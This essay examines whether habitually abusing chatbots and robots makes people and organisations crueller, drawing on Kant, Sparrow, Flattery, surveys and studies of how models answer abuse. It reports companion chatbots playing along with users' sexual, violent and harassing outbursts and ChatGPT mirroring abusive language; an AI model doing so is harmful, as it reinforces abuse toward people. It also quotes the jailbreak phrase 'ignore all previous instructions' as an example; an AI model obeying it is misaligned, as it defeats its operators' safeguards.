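# Does routinely mistreating AI systems change the people and institutions that do it?

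## What counts as mistreating an AI system, and what change in people would mean

Mistreating an AI system means treating it in a way that would be cruel or degrading if the system could feel. Users insult chatbots, testers play abusers to find out how a model fails, and some researchers push models into producing text that reads as distress. People dispute whether the models suffer. A separate question is whether routinely doing such things makes people, and the organisations they work in, harsher toward other people and animals. That question remains open even if no model feels anything, because any habit would form in the person, who also deals with colleagues, children and pets.

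In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, a researcher recalls a man whose company used an internal chatbot to help new employees. He had noticed that one person was far more abusive to it than anyone else, and he asked whether this was a matter for human resources. The researcher replied that nobody knows.

People swear at printers too, and hardly anyone reports it as misconduct. Unlike printers, chatbots answer. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* attributes the urge to be polite to an unfeeling machine to its ability to communicate in natural-sounding language, sometimes in a humanlike voice.

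### Why a program answers abuse in human-sounding words

A language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it continues a conversation as a helpful assistant would. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. In human writing, people who are insulted often apologise, plead, sulk or hit back. A model trained on that writing continues an insult with similar responses, and the later training changes which of them it produces most often.

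All of these reactions occur in practice. Pittinsky (2025), in *Rudeness Without Reckoning?*, admits to barking orders at chatbots and finds that they apologise and promise to do better. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, describes research in which ChatGPT kept up heated arguments with swearing and sarcasm. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, played along with roughly 60 to 70% of users' sexual and violent outbursts and about 45% of their harassment.

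How an AI system reacts to abuse also depends heavily on the product. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models through the same five-message script, which escalated from a harmless request through frustration and insult to sustained personal abuse. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of 48 runs. Claude Fable 5 never did that, but in 42 of 48 runs it stepped back while offering to help later. Grok 4.5 continued with substantive work in 44. Guey and colleagues treat these replies as properties of generated text and make no claim about internal states. A reply such as "I will leave the conversation here" is therefore poor evidence of hurt, but it may still affect the person reading it because a hurt person might write the same thing.

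### Form, purpose and repetition

The practices that people call abuse of AI differ in their form, their purpose and how often the same person repeats them.

Whether something counts as mistreatment depends on its form. Pittinsky's curt "Fix this" would be impolite to a colleague but hardly cruel, so it doesn't count. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) uses a broader definition with three parts: hostility, such as insults and threats; coercion, which includes jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions) and false claims of authority; and requests for sexual, violent or hateful text. Only hostility clearly fits the narrower definition used here. Someone who types "ignore all previous instructions" is trying to get around a safeguard, and someone who asks for a racist joke is degrading a group of people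 rather than the model. Automatic filters are bad at separating these cases. When Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that a standard moderation filter had marked as harassment but their own list of hostile phrases had missed, only 8.1% targeted the assistant.

What the conduct might do to a person depends partly on its purpose and how often it is repeated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included both in a usage rule that took effect on 12 November 2026 and forbids abuse that is "sustained and needless".

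| Practice | Form | Usual purpose | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults from users | Swearing and insults aimed at the chatbot | Venting, mostly after a failure | Anything from one outburst to a daily habit |
| Threats in prompts | A threat of punishment or harm attached to a request | A better answer | Often a saved template that software sends many times |
| Red-teaming in an abuser's role | Scripted or improvised abuse | Finding the model's failures | Daily, for people who do it as a job |
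| Research that induces distress-like output | Staged rejection, threats or hopeless tasks | Knowledge about the model | As long as the experiment runs |
| Degrading jokes among staff | Slurs and mockery about the model, told to colleagues | Amusement, fitting in | Recurrent, with no natural end |

Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary would, in order to find its failures. The number of abusive messages in such a test may be a poor measure of how much abuse anyone wrote. The main part of the experiment by Guey and colleagues sent 1,152 messages at the level of insult or worse, but these came from 48 prewritten texts, which software sent to eight models three times each. A tester who improvises cruelty for six hours a day does quite different work from someone who runs such software, though both would be called red-teamers. Similarly, an engineer may write a threat into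 a prompt template once and never think of it again. Hoping that the threat will improve the model's answers is not unreasonable, since Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reports an experiment in which ruder prompts did better.

Jokes are an unusual case because people can tell them without an AI system present. The magazine Dazed has catalogued slurs for AI, such as "clanker", and notes that many derive from historic slurs against people. When someone tells such a joke at work, some of the colleagues listening may have been called the original word. That gives an organisation reason to care about these jokes even while it is unsettled whether habits of mistreating AI carry over to people.

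The timing of abuse within a conversation is a rough clue to its purpose. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreaks cluster in a user's first message, while insults and threats build up as a session goes on, so users seem to plan the jailbreaks but not the insults and threats.

### How common the abuse is

The largest recent figures come from a November 2026 report by Searchable, an analytics company. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, the company analysed 8 million messages that users exchanged with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the main result, that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one of the three in the past year. Searchable counted swear words and slurs per 10,000 words. The national figure was 19.1, or about one word in 520, and men used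 33% more derogatory language than women.

*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. Users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24.

Searchable also compared complaints that contained profanity with calm corrections. 24 Канал reports that by the end of the conversation, the chatbot had fixed 31% of the problems in the profane complaints and left 35% unfixed, compared with 41% and 24% for calm corrections. (About a third of each group apparently fell into neither class.) The comparison can't show whether swearing makes the answers worse, because people also swear more when a problem is difficult, and difficult problems get fixed less often whatever the tone.

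The 33% may be unreliable because a count of swear words picks up plenty that is not abuse of the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues wrote search patterns specifically to catch profanity addressed to the assistant, but in a checked sample only 11.5% of the hits actually were. The rest were things like quoted text, fiction and role-play. Searchable may have filtered its messages better, but the published coverage does not describe how.

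Surveys that ask people directly give very different figures. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 6% of people insult them, based on a poll of 1,005 people by the German industry association Bitkom. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* covers a survey by Tidio, a chatbot vendor, in which most people admitted to swearing at a chatbot at least once. I would not average these results, because insulting is narrower than swearing and the surveys cover different countries and periods. The gap between men and women is more consistent. Bitkom found 9% of men and 3% of women insulted AI bots, and in Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 34% of men and 20% of women thought it fine to be rude to AI.

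Counting messages instead of people gives a much smaller number. Zeng and colleagues analyzed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors try out and compare models. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.90% of user messages contained mistreatment, which they define broadly. They warn that traffic on a testing site is not typical. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because if every message had an independent 0.9% chance of being hostile, a user would need to send only about 45 messages to have a one-in-three chance of sending at least one hostile message. Real hostility clusters in certain users, so this calculation is crude, but it shows that the 33% is weak evidence of habit, since many of those people may have lost their temper only once.

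The absolute numbers are still large. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. A third of chatbot users would be about one in six US adults.

### Duties, dispositions and norms

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, which includes a child but not a hammer. People owe a direct duty to the being it concerns, such as the duty not to torment a child. They owe an indirect duty to someone other than the thing it concerns. Kant, for example, thought people owe it to humanity not to torment a dog. If models feel nothing and cannot be wronged, any duty not to abuse them has to be indirect, and anyone who asserts such a duty has to identify the people or animals that the abuse would harm.

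A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel and act in a certain way, and a person's character is made of dispositions. Snapping at a chatbot after a bad night's sleep does not necessarily reveal one. Spillover occurs when behaviour or attitudes carry over from dealings with machines to dealings with people or animals. Parents were worried about spillover when they complained that voice assistants were teaching their children to bark orders. BBC Science Focus reports that Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage "please" and "thank you". An institutional norm is a shared expectation within an organisation about what its members do and what they tolerate. Because a norm can outlast the people who started it, a change in an institution is more than the sum of changes in its staff.

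### The causal chain

The worry is justified only if four things happen in sequence: the act engages the disposition to cruelty, repetition strengthens that disposition, the strengthened disposition carries over to people or animals, and it spreads through an organisation. The employee who abused the company chatbot can illustrate this sequence, though only the abuse is on record and the rest is supposition.

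Suppose an employee asks a chatbot how to file an expense claim, gets a wrong answer and calls it a worthless idiot. The first link holds only if the insult draws on whatever makes a person cruel, and not only on the irritation that makes people slam a jammed drawer. It would be a sign of cruelty if he enjoyed the apology, or kept insulting the chatbot after the problem was solved to get another one.

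Suppose he does, and keeps it up for three months. If the second link holds, his reluctance wears down through habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, so the insults come sooner and get nastier. The opposite could also happen, because he may get bored or feel better after venting.

In the third link, the habit carries over to people. A new colleague asks him the same question that the chatbot used to get wrong, and he answers her in the tone he practised on the chatbot. Many people would not do this. BBC Science Focus points out that people seem to compartmentalise well, and that playing Grand Theft Auto does not lead players to run people over in the car park.

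In the fourth link, the behavior spreads to his team. Colleagues pass his transcripts around because they are funny, two of them start writing their own, and a manager who sees the logs says nothing. The next new employees learn that this is how people here deal with anyone who is slow.

Each of the four links can fail separately, and the chance that all of them hold is the product of the chances at each step. If each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all four would hold one time in sixteen. This number is only an illustration, but it shows why even good evidence for a single link does not establish the worry. The links also do not have to occur in this order. A team could copy the abuse of the chatbot without anyone becoming ruder to people, in which case the organisation would have changed only in how it treats software.

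Another explanation also fits these facts: the man may have been harsh to begin with, and the chatbot merely gave him somewhere to show it. His rudeness to the machine would then not have caused his rudeness to his new colleague, or the reverse. Data from Zeng and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously, because much of the hostility was present from the user's first message. The share of users whose first message was harassing ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another, before any model had replied. After a reply, the spread between models was far narrower.

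### What would count as change

In this report, a person has changed if mistreating AI systems leads them to treat people or animals worse than they did before, or worse than they would have otherwise, and if this lasts. They might write harsher reviews of junior staff, be slower to help a colleague in tears, or handle their dog more roughly. A bad mood after an afternoon of playing an abuser does not count if it lifts by the next morning. Being ruder to the chatbot does not count either, because that is part of the mistreatment, not an effect of it.

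Much of the present commentary skips this step. *Illusions of Intimacy* warns that abusive exchanges with companion chatbots can normalise abuse in society. In support of Anthropic's rule, 葉 quotes Chris Donnelly, chief executive of Searchable, who expects it to curb demeaning behaviour that could spread to how people treat each other. Both claims may be right, but they draw on records of what users typed to a machine, which don't show how those users treated other people.

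Change in an institution would show in what it rewards, what it tolerates and what it no longer notices. A red team that gives a prize for the cruellest transcript rewards cruelty, perhaps without meaning to. A manager who reads abuse in the onboarding logs and does nothing is tolerating it. A failure to notice is the hardest change to detect because it leaves so little evidence. For example, a review form might stop asking why an experiment needs distress-like output, and nobody remembers that it used to ask. An institution can change in these ways without any employee becoming crueller. The change harms people when the organisation handles complaints from testers, users or the public with the same indifference.

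## The argument from consequences: cruelty as a habit that spreads to people

People made this argument about animals long before they made it about machines. William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) follow Tom Nero, who begins by tormenting animals, goes on to murder and ends on the dissecting table. *Brutalisation Argument*, published by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, uses the prints to illustrate the idea behind early animal protection laws, that people who are cruel to animals become dangerous to other people. Immanuel Kant turned this idea into a philosophical argument, in two versions that need different evidence.

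### Kant on cruelty to animals

Kant held that people have duties only to beings that can reason and govern themselves. He accepted that animals feel pain, but he did not think they meet this condition, so he concluded that people owe them nothing. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as his students' notes, he treats the duty not to be cruel to animals as one that people owe to one another. His example is a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. According to Kant, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages the humanity in himself that he owes to mankind, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

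The other version is in section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004) describes this section as the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised. In this version, a person owes it to himself not to be cruel to animals. Animals are similar enough to humans that their suffering arouses *Mitgefühl*, or shared feeling. Kant thought this feeling had no moral worth of its own but was very useful for treating other people well. He argued that cruelty dulls it, so a cruel person destroys part of what makes him capable of behaving morally.

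Kant drew a surprising number of practical rules from this, as Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, explains. People may slaughter animals only painlessly and may not work them beyond their strength. They should be grateful to an old horse or dog as if it had been a member of the household. Experimenters may not inflict agony for the sake of mere speculation when they could reach the same end another way. (That last rule would transfer easily to researchers who push a model into distress-like output.)

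Critics object that Kant's argument depends on a dubious claim about human psychology. Camenzind answers that this affects only the *Lectures*, because section 17 forbids torturing an animal even if no other person would ever suffer as a result. This defence only partly succeeds, because section 17 still depends on the psychological claim that cruelty dulls the cruel man's compassion. It needs the first two links of the causal chain, whereas the *Lectures* need the first three.

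### From animals to robots and chatbots

David Levy applied a similar idea to robots in 2009. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, quotes his main worry, that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept the same behaviour toward people. Levy rejected the comparison with animals because animals suffer and robots do not. He was concerned about the example the abuser sets for others, so his argument could hold even if the abuser never changed.

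The best-known version came three years later. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) begins with parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, partly because the toy is expensive and partly because a child who kicks it might go on to kick the cat. Darling thinks adults are also prone to confuse lifelike objects with living things. One of her examples is a US Army test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test, which he called inhumane, because he could not bear to watch the burned robot drag itself forward on its last leg. Darling extends Kant's idea that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves to the treatment of robotic companions.

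She is more cautious about the law. Legislators would have to define "social robot" and decide what counts as mistreating one, enforcement would cost money, and owners would lose some control over their property. Her suggested definition requires a physical body, which excludes chatbots.

Writers applied the argument to chatbots in October 2026, around the time Anthropic announced its rule against cruelty toward its models. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, wrote that cruelty even to something that feels no pain might corrode the perpetrator's moral habits. She draws on Kant's later version, in which the duty is to oneself. Her title, however, points to a risk that such a policy humanises the machine.

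Regev (2026), in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, uses the version from the *Lectures*. He was responding to BadClaude, a desktop tool that lets users crack an animated whip across Claude's window to interrupt it and hurry it along. Regev thinks people are notoriously bad at confining a behaviour to one setting. His example is children who learn to swear with their friends and later let a word slip at the family dinner table. This is a good example of spillover but not of dulled compassion, because the child has picked up a habit of speech and may be as kind as before. Someone who types insults all day could carry over the wording in the same way.

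### The argument in numbered premises

Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, gives the most careful statement of the machine version. His argument has two premises: regularly treating sentient-like robots badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly, and people ought to avoid things that have this effect. ("Sentient-like" means looking and behaving like something that can feel pleasure and pain.) His explanation of the first premise contains three separate claims. Written out in full and applied to AI systems, the argument is as follows:

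1. Some AI systems respond to abuse in ways that set off people's moral reactions to suffering, such as a reluctance to continue.
2. People who regularly override these reactions weaken them.
3. The same reactions restrain people from treating one another badly, so people in whom they are weaker treat others worse.
4. People ought to avoid what makes them more likely to treat others badly.
5. Therefore, people ought to avoid regularly mistreating such AI systems.

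Premises 1 to 3 are empirical and correspond to the first three links of the causal chain. Premise 4 is a moral claim. No premise covers the fourth link, in which the behaviour spreads through an organisation, so a conclusion about organisations needs an additional premise. Levy's point about setting an example would be a natural candidate.

The mechanism Flattery describes is a loss of restraint, which is a little different from a growing taste for cruelty. A man who keeps kicking stray dogs might never come to enjoy it, but he could still lose some of his aversion to causing pain. The argument also covers only what people do "regularly", so it doesn't apply to a user who swears at a chatbot once after a bad answer.

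Hardly anyone would deny premise 4, but it can't be an absolute rule. *Flattery* acknowledges that a third drink or a stressful job such as policing makes people more likely to treat others badly, yet banning either would go too far. The conclusion therefore gives a reason against mistreating AI systems, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Nobody has shown that the harm carries over

When Flattery wrote, he knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. The nearest substitute is research on cruelty to animals. Darling points to laws in many US states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney accepts that the two often occur together but objects that this does not show one causes the other, since an aggressive person may hurt whatever is nearby. Regev mentions that Jeffrey Dahmer impaled a dog's head years before he murdered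 a man, but says the first act did not directly cause the second.

In a 2018 critique of the animal comparison, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that farmers and abattoir workers do a kind of violence to animals without becoming violent toward people. The philosopher John Danaher goes through their case point by point in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). He doubts that good evidence on whether cruelty spreads to people will arrive soon, because violence has many causes, any one of which is unlikely to have an outsized effect, and because research on violent media has found weak effects and led to bitter disputes.

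Flattery has two replies. First, the lack of proof is not surprising, because no ethics board would approve a study that waits to see whether participants assault someone. Second, even if an underlying callousness explains both kinds of abuse, abusing animals may entrench that callousness. The first reply explains the lack of proof for violence, but not for the milder changes that matter in an office, which researchers could measure ethically. The second reply is plausible, but Flattery offers no direct evidence for it. Together, the replies show that the premise could be true, but they don't make it much more probable.

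Some defenders of this argument think it is enough that cruelty might spread to people. Flattery quotes Anderson, who wrote in 2011 that ethical laws must require respect for machines "if there is any chance" that people's behaviour toward one another would otherwise suffer. That standard is too low to be useful, because there is also some chance that courtesy to machines makes people worse, for instance by using up their patience.

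### People know that it is a machine

Johnson and Verdicchio argue mainly that animals are a poor model for robots because animals suffer and robots do not. This objection is strong if the question is whether robots can be wronged, though Danaher disputes it because he thinks behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of suffering. The objection is much weaker against the indirect argument, because Kant's reason for sparing the dog did not depend on whether the dog felt pain.

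People's beliefs about the target are a more serious matter. Sweeney points out that people believe an animal cries because it is in pain, and explicitly do not believe this of a robot. She proposes thinking of a social robot as a mechanical object overlaid with a fictional character. People cry at films and laugh about it minutes later, and few make life decisions out of sympathy for a character. She expects the distress of watching someone smash a robot to fade the same way.

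Flattery replies that moral reactions depend mainly on what people see and much less on what they believe. In experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in 2007, people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. In 2015, when Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, many viewers were upset, though nobody thought the robot could suffer. Flattery also cites Coghlan and colleagues, who warn against inferring from such responses that people think the robots are alive. If they are right, people react this way even while believing that nothing is suffering.

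Darling's workshop is his most vivid case. She let groups play with robotic baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, then told them to punish the toys and finally to destroy them. Flattery reports that every participant refused, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports that after much agonizing one man hit a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent.

All of this supports premise 1 but gives little support to premises 2 and 3, because nobody in these examples repeated the act for months and nobody checked how the participants treated people afterwards. The hatchet blow shows that a person can override his reluctance once, but not how repetition would affect that reluctance.

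The evidence also suggests that some people are more at risk than others. Darling notes that videos of people "torturing" the same toy dinosaurs amused some commenters and greatly upset others. Flattery's mechanism wears down reluctance, so it would not apply to someone who feels none. It would apply most to people who feel reluctant but carry on, such as a conscientious tester whose job is to keep pushing the model after its replies turn into pleas.

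### Changing the machine instead

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that if cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller, society could respond in a way it can't with animals such as dogs. Besides restricting what people do to robots, it could restrict how companies design them, so that they look less human and show no signs of suffering.

Flattery defends the indirect argument but ends up close to their position. He thinks people who accept the argument should want designers to minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a good reason for it, since this removes the risk at its source. Telling users that the machine is only a machine would not be enough, because on his account the reactions occur anyway. Danaher doubts that redesign can go very far, because people anthropomorphise almost anything that seems to act on its own.

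For chatbots, this option looks fairly practical. A developer could train a model to answer abuse flatly, without pleading, and the models Guey and colleagues tested already differ widely in how they respond. The option would not help researchers who study distress-like output, because they need the model to produce it.

### Violent games and fiction

If mistreating something that only seems to suffer makes people worse, then it seems that games like *Mortal Kombat*, in which players kill their opponents' characters by pulling out their organs, must do so too, and perhaps cruel novels as well. Sweeney uses the comparison as a warning. After several school shootings in the United States in the late 1990s, almost 200 articles blamed shooter games, but she considers the evidence for a causal connection hopelessly weak.

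The argument is a reason to object to games only if they make people treat others worse. The comparison with games is evidence about premises 2 and 3. If years of simulated killing leave players unchanged, a few insults to a chatbot probably do little. The strength of this evidence depends on what the research on games found and on how similar the two activities are.

Regev thinks rapport is what separates chatbots from video game characters. A character in *Grand Theft Auto* is part of the scenery and soon respawns, whereas many people have confided in a chatbot for years. This makes sense for users of companion apps, but it doesn't fit a tester who opens a new conversation every few minutes. Flattery answers that a robot's physical body probably makes it seem more sentient than a character on a screen. That counts against applying his argument to chatbots, which are usually words on a screen.

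A point that Sweeney borrows from the philosopher Marcus Schulzke gives a better reason to distrust the comparison. Pressing buttons on a controller is nothing like firing a gun, just as mastering *Guitar Hero* does not help anyone learn the guitar. She concedes that this defence is harder to make for robots, because kicking a robot is physically similar to kicking a person. Written insults are even more alike, since an employee who calls a chatbot worthless uses the same keyboard and words that he would use on a colleague. Sweeney would answer that it still feels different if he believes that nobody is hurt. She is probably right about most people, but the habit of phrasing might still carry over.

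### The wrong reason

Arthur Schopenhauer was appalled that Kant treated animals as things and forbade cruelty to them only for the sake of humans. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) makes the same objection by comparing a kitten to a teddy bear. If the kitten matters only because people care about it, then ripping off its head is no worse than ripping off the bear's. Kant's further reason, that the act might make someone violent toward people, still leaves out the harm to the kitten.

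This objection is powerful for animals but much weaker for a machine that feels nothing, because such a machine really is like the teddy bear. Several philosophers have nonetheless objected that the indirect argument gives robots no moral claim of their own. Flattery answers that this is not a fault, because the argument starts from the assumption that robots have no such claim.

Some people will still feel that tormenting a pleading chatbot for fun is wrong even if nobody is ever worse off. Robert Sparrow, for one, thinks such an act is wrong because of the vice it displays. The argument from consequences can't justify that feeling, because on consequences alone, abuse that affects nobody is harmless. That would include most of the abusive messages that software sends automatically from a script.

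### A harmless outlet

Mistreating machines might even make people kinder. Sweeney suggests that games and sports work partly because they let people release aggression safely, and she finds it "not inconceivable" that damaging robots could do the same. Damaging robots might also help people understand their aggressive feelings, or simply amuse them, as flinging a video game skateboarder at a wall amuses children.

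Some people object that insulting a chatbot is a useful outlet that makes people gentler with their colleagues. The usual reply is that practice strengthens a habit, so letting off steam makes another outburst more likely. Experiments on venting can test which of the two happens. Whatever the results, anyone who makes this objection accepts that behaviour toward machines affects behaviour toward people, and disagrees only about the direction. They cannot easily also claim that people keep machines and humans entirely separate.

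### Cheapening persons

In her 2010 paper *Robots should be slaves*, Joanna Bryson worried about giving machines too much consideration. According to Flattery, she holds that treating robots as similar to humans dehumanises humans and diverts care and limited resources from people who need them. She did not discuss the Kantian argument, but her objection bears directly on it because she and its proponents both want to protect people. If courtesy to machines dehumanises people, a rule requiring it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

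Tech Policy Press' *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* argues that people who believe today's chatbots are sentient are easier to manipulate and may become isolated from family and friends. An employer who tells staff to be kind to a chatbot because of its feelings could encourage this belief.

The best reply is that a rule about how people treat a chatbot doesn't require anyone to believe the chatbot is a person. A manager can forbid staff to torment it for the sake of the people in the office, just as she can forbid them to scream at the photocopier. Refraining from an insult also takes no care away from anyone. Bryson's objection is much stronger against giving robots legal rights or spending money on their comfort. It is also a good reason to word such rules carefully, since a ban on "cruelty" to a model suggests that there is someone there to be cruel to.

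### If spillover is real but small

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has 100 employees who habitually insult its chatbot for no purpose and ten testers who play abusive users. Before this began, each of these 110 people snapped at a colleague ten times a year.

| Invented quantity | Habitual insulters | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10 |
| Snapping at colleagues, per person per year | 10 | 10 |
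| Increase if spillover is real | 3% | 15% |
| Extra incidents per year if it is real | 30 | 15 |
| Chance of spillover minus chance of an outlet effect | 20% − 10% = 10% | 20% − 10% = 10% |
| Expected extra incidents per year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lost by stopping | Almost nothing | 40 harmful replies to users that the tests would have caught |

The calculation uses a 20% chance that spillover is real, a 10% chance that abuse works as an outlet and reduces snapping by as much as spillover would increase it, and a 70% chance that abuse has neither effect. It leaves out any spread to other colleagues.

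If spillover is real, the average insulter snaps at someone about one extra time every three years. Neither he nor his manager would notice, but the firm would have 30 more incidents a year. Allowing for doubt about whether spillover is real reduces the expected number to three, which is still reason enough to stop, because the insults achieve nothing. Each tester is affected more than each insulter, but the testers should continue if a harmful reply to a user is at least as bad as a sharp word to a colleague. Their manager could reduce the risk by having software send the scripted abuse, if this still catches most of the failures.

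A small effect therefore supports a modest rule against needless abuse, but not legal protection for machines, which would have the drawbacks Darling lists. Sweeney's paper is consistent with this because it argues against legislation. She remarks that teaching a child to sacrifice teddy bears is legal but is not good parenting.

The result also depends on the estimates. If the chance of an outlet effect were 30% instead of 10%, the expected change among the insulters would be three fewer incidents a year, and the firm should let them continue if only consequences matter.

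## The argument from character: whether the act is vicious whatever follows

Suppose an employee spends his evenings making a chatbot plead, laughs at the pleas, and is as pleasant as ever to everyone he meets. Judged only by its consequences, his behavior isn't wrong. On the argument from character it is, because enjoying or indulging in cruelty expresses a bad disposition, which is a fault in the person even if nobody is ever treated worse.

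The argument comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle in which philosophers judge acts by the character that produces them. Aristotle thought people acquire character through habit, becoming just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things. But a virtue or vice, once acquired, consists of feelings and judgements as well as actions. A generous person is glad to give, and a spiteful person enjoys other people's failures even when he keeps quiet about it.

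The argument from character requires only the first step in the causal chain, that the act comes from cruelty and not just from irritation, so it does not depend on spillover. An act that comes from cruelty is already vicious, though matters are worse if repetition also strengthens the cruelty.

Ordinary people reason this way too. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI they did not believe was sentient. Many explained their reluctance by saying that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character, though participants still harmed the AI in about 1.8 of 3 rounds on average. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), people watched videos of someone abusing a robot, and one viewer remarked that the abuser's "inner bully" was showing. Viewers said such things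 about robots with a somewhat human shape, but mostly denied that a spider-like robot deserved any moral consideration. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found a similar shift from talk of property to talk of character as robots became more lifelike. The videos showed physical abuse, so people may react less strongly to typed insults.

### Sparrow's three cases

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, works this argument out in most detail. He starts from the Boston Dynamics video of a man kicking a robot dog. Since not everyone minds the kick, he adds three imaginary cases:

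- A man owns a realistic robot dog that flinches, cowers and cries out. He beats it in a growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat.
- A man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is considerate to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it.
- Your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. You may never find out.

Sparrow expects most people to see something wrong in all three, although the robots feel nothing and the owners damage only their own property.

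But these cases do not all support the same conclusion. The black butler and the lookalike stand for real people, so what the owner does to them shows what he thinks of those people. Only the beaten dog comes close to plain cruelty toward a machine. An ordinary chatbot doesn't stand for anyone, so the butler and lookalike cases apply better to unusual uses, such as a man who tells a chatbot to answer as his ex-wife and then abuses it.

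In his 2017 paper on sex robots, *Robots, Rape, and Representation*, Sparrow argues that what an act represents depends on how the community understands it, not on what the person privately intends. By that standard, insulting a chatbot has no settled meaning yet, because some people see it as bullying and others see it as no different from swearing at a printer.

### Why Sparrow does not rely on cruel habits

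Sparrow calls the argument from consequences the "cruel habits" argument and is inclined to believe it. His 2017 paper compares violent fantasy with advertising. Companies spend billions associating their products with pleasure because this makes people buy them, so a robot that associates violence with pleasure might make people more inclined to violence.

Sparrow objects that the causal argument against robot abuse will persuade hardly anyone who doesn't already agree, because it relies on research into violent media, where the dispute is entrenched. He also warns roboticists against dismissing the causal claim, because a robot that teaches children is useless unless what they learn from it carries over to the rest of their lives.

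He sets the dispute aside by using virtue ethics to ask what sort of person would "torture" a robot. He answers that only a cruel person would take pleasure in it, so the pleasure is enough to make the act vicious.

### Why kindness to a robot does not count

Sparrow holds that people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but hardly ever real virtues. He thinks beating a robot dog can show cruelty, which seems to imply that treating it well can show kindness. But he doesn't think someone shows kindness by patting the robot every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it gently.

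Part of Sparrow's explanation is that people are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. Aristotle observed that there are many ways to go wrong and few to go right, and Sparrow adds that overlooking a vice does more damage than overlooking a virtue. People therefore regard a bungled attempt at murder as nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly bungled attempt to help makes them doubt that the helper cared much. Since a robot can't be hurt or helped, kindness to it is weaker evidence of virtue, but cruelty to it is no weaker as evidence of vice.

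This explains only why kindness to a robot counts for less. Sparrow uses practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what is worth pursuing and how to achieve it in a particular situation, to explain why it counts for nothing. Aristotle thought every virtue requires practical wisdom. A practically wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from being patted, so patting it is not an exercise of kindness. Vice does not require practical wisdom, so even a foolish person can be cruel.

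Sparrow allows some exceptions. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog may be showing real kindness, and someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing concern for dogs. Neil Jordan is more generous in *Duty, Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics. He thinks a person who absent-mindedly thanks a coffee machine shows good manners and a measure of decent character, if only by mistake.

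If Sparrow is right, an employer can object to tormenting a chatbot for fun without asking anyone to say "please" to it. Politeness would be optional and would earn no moral credit.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. He argues that vice also requires knowledge, because nobody can deliberately do wrong without understanding what he is doing and to whom. He also compares being kind to a robot to training in a flight simulator, where pilots learn real skills without leaving the ground. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports only the causal claim that practising on robots might make people kind later. Sparrow leaves that claim open, and it would also apply to practising cruelty. The point about knowledge is more damaging to Sparrow's argument, because it leads to the objection that a person can't be cruel to something he knows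 is a machine.

### Entitlement and the people around the abuser

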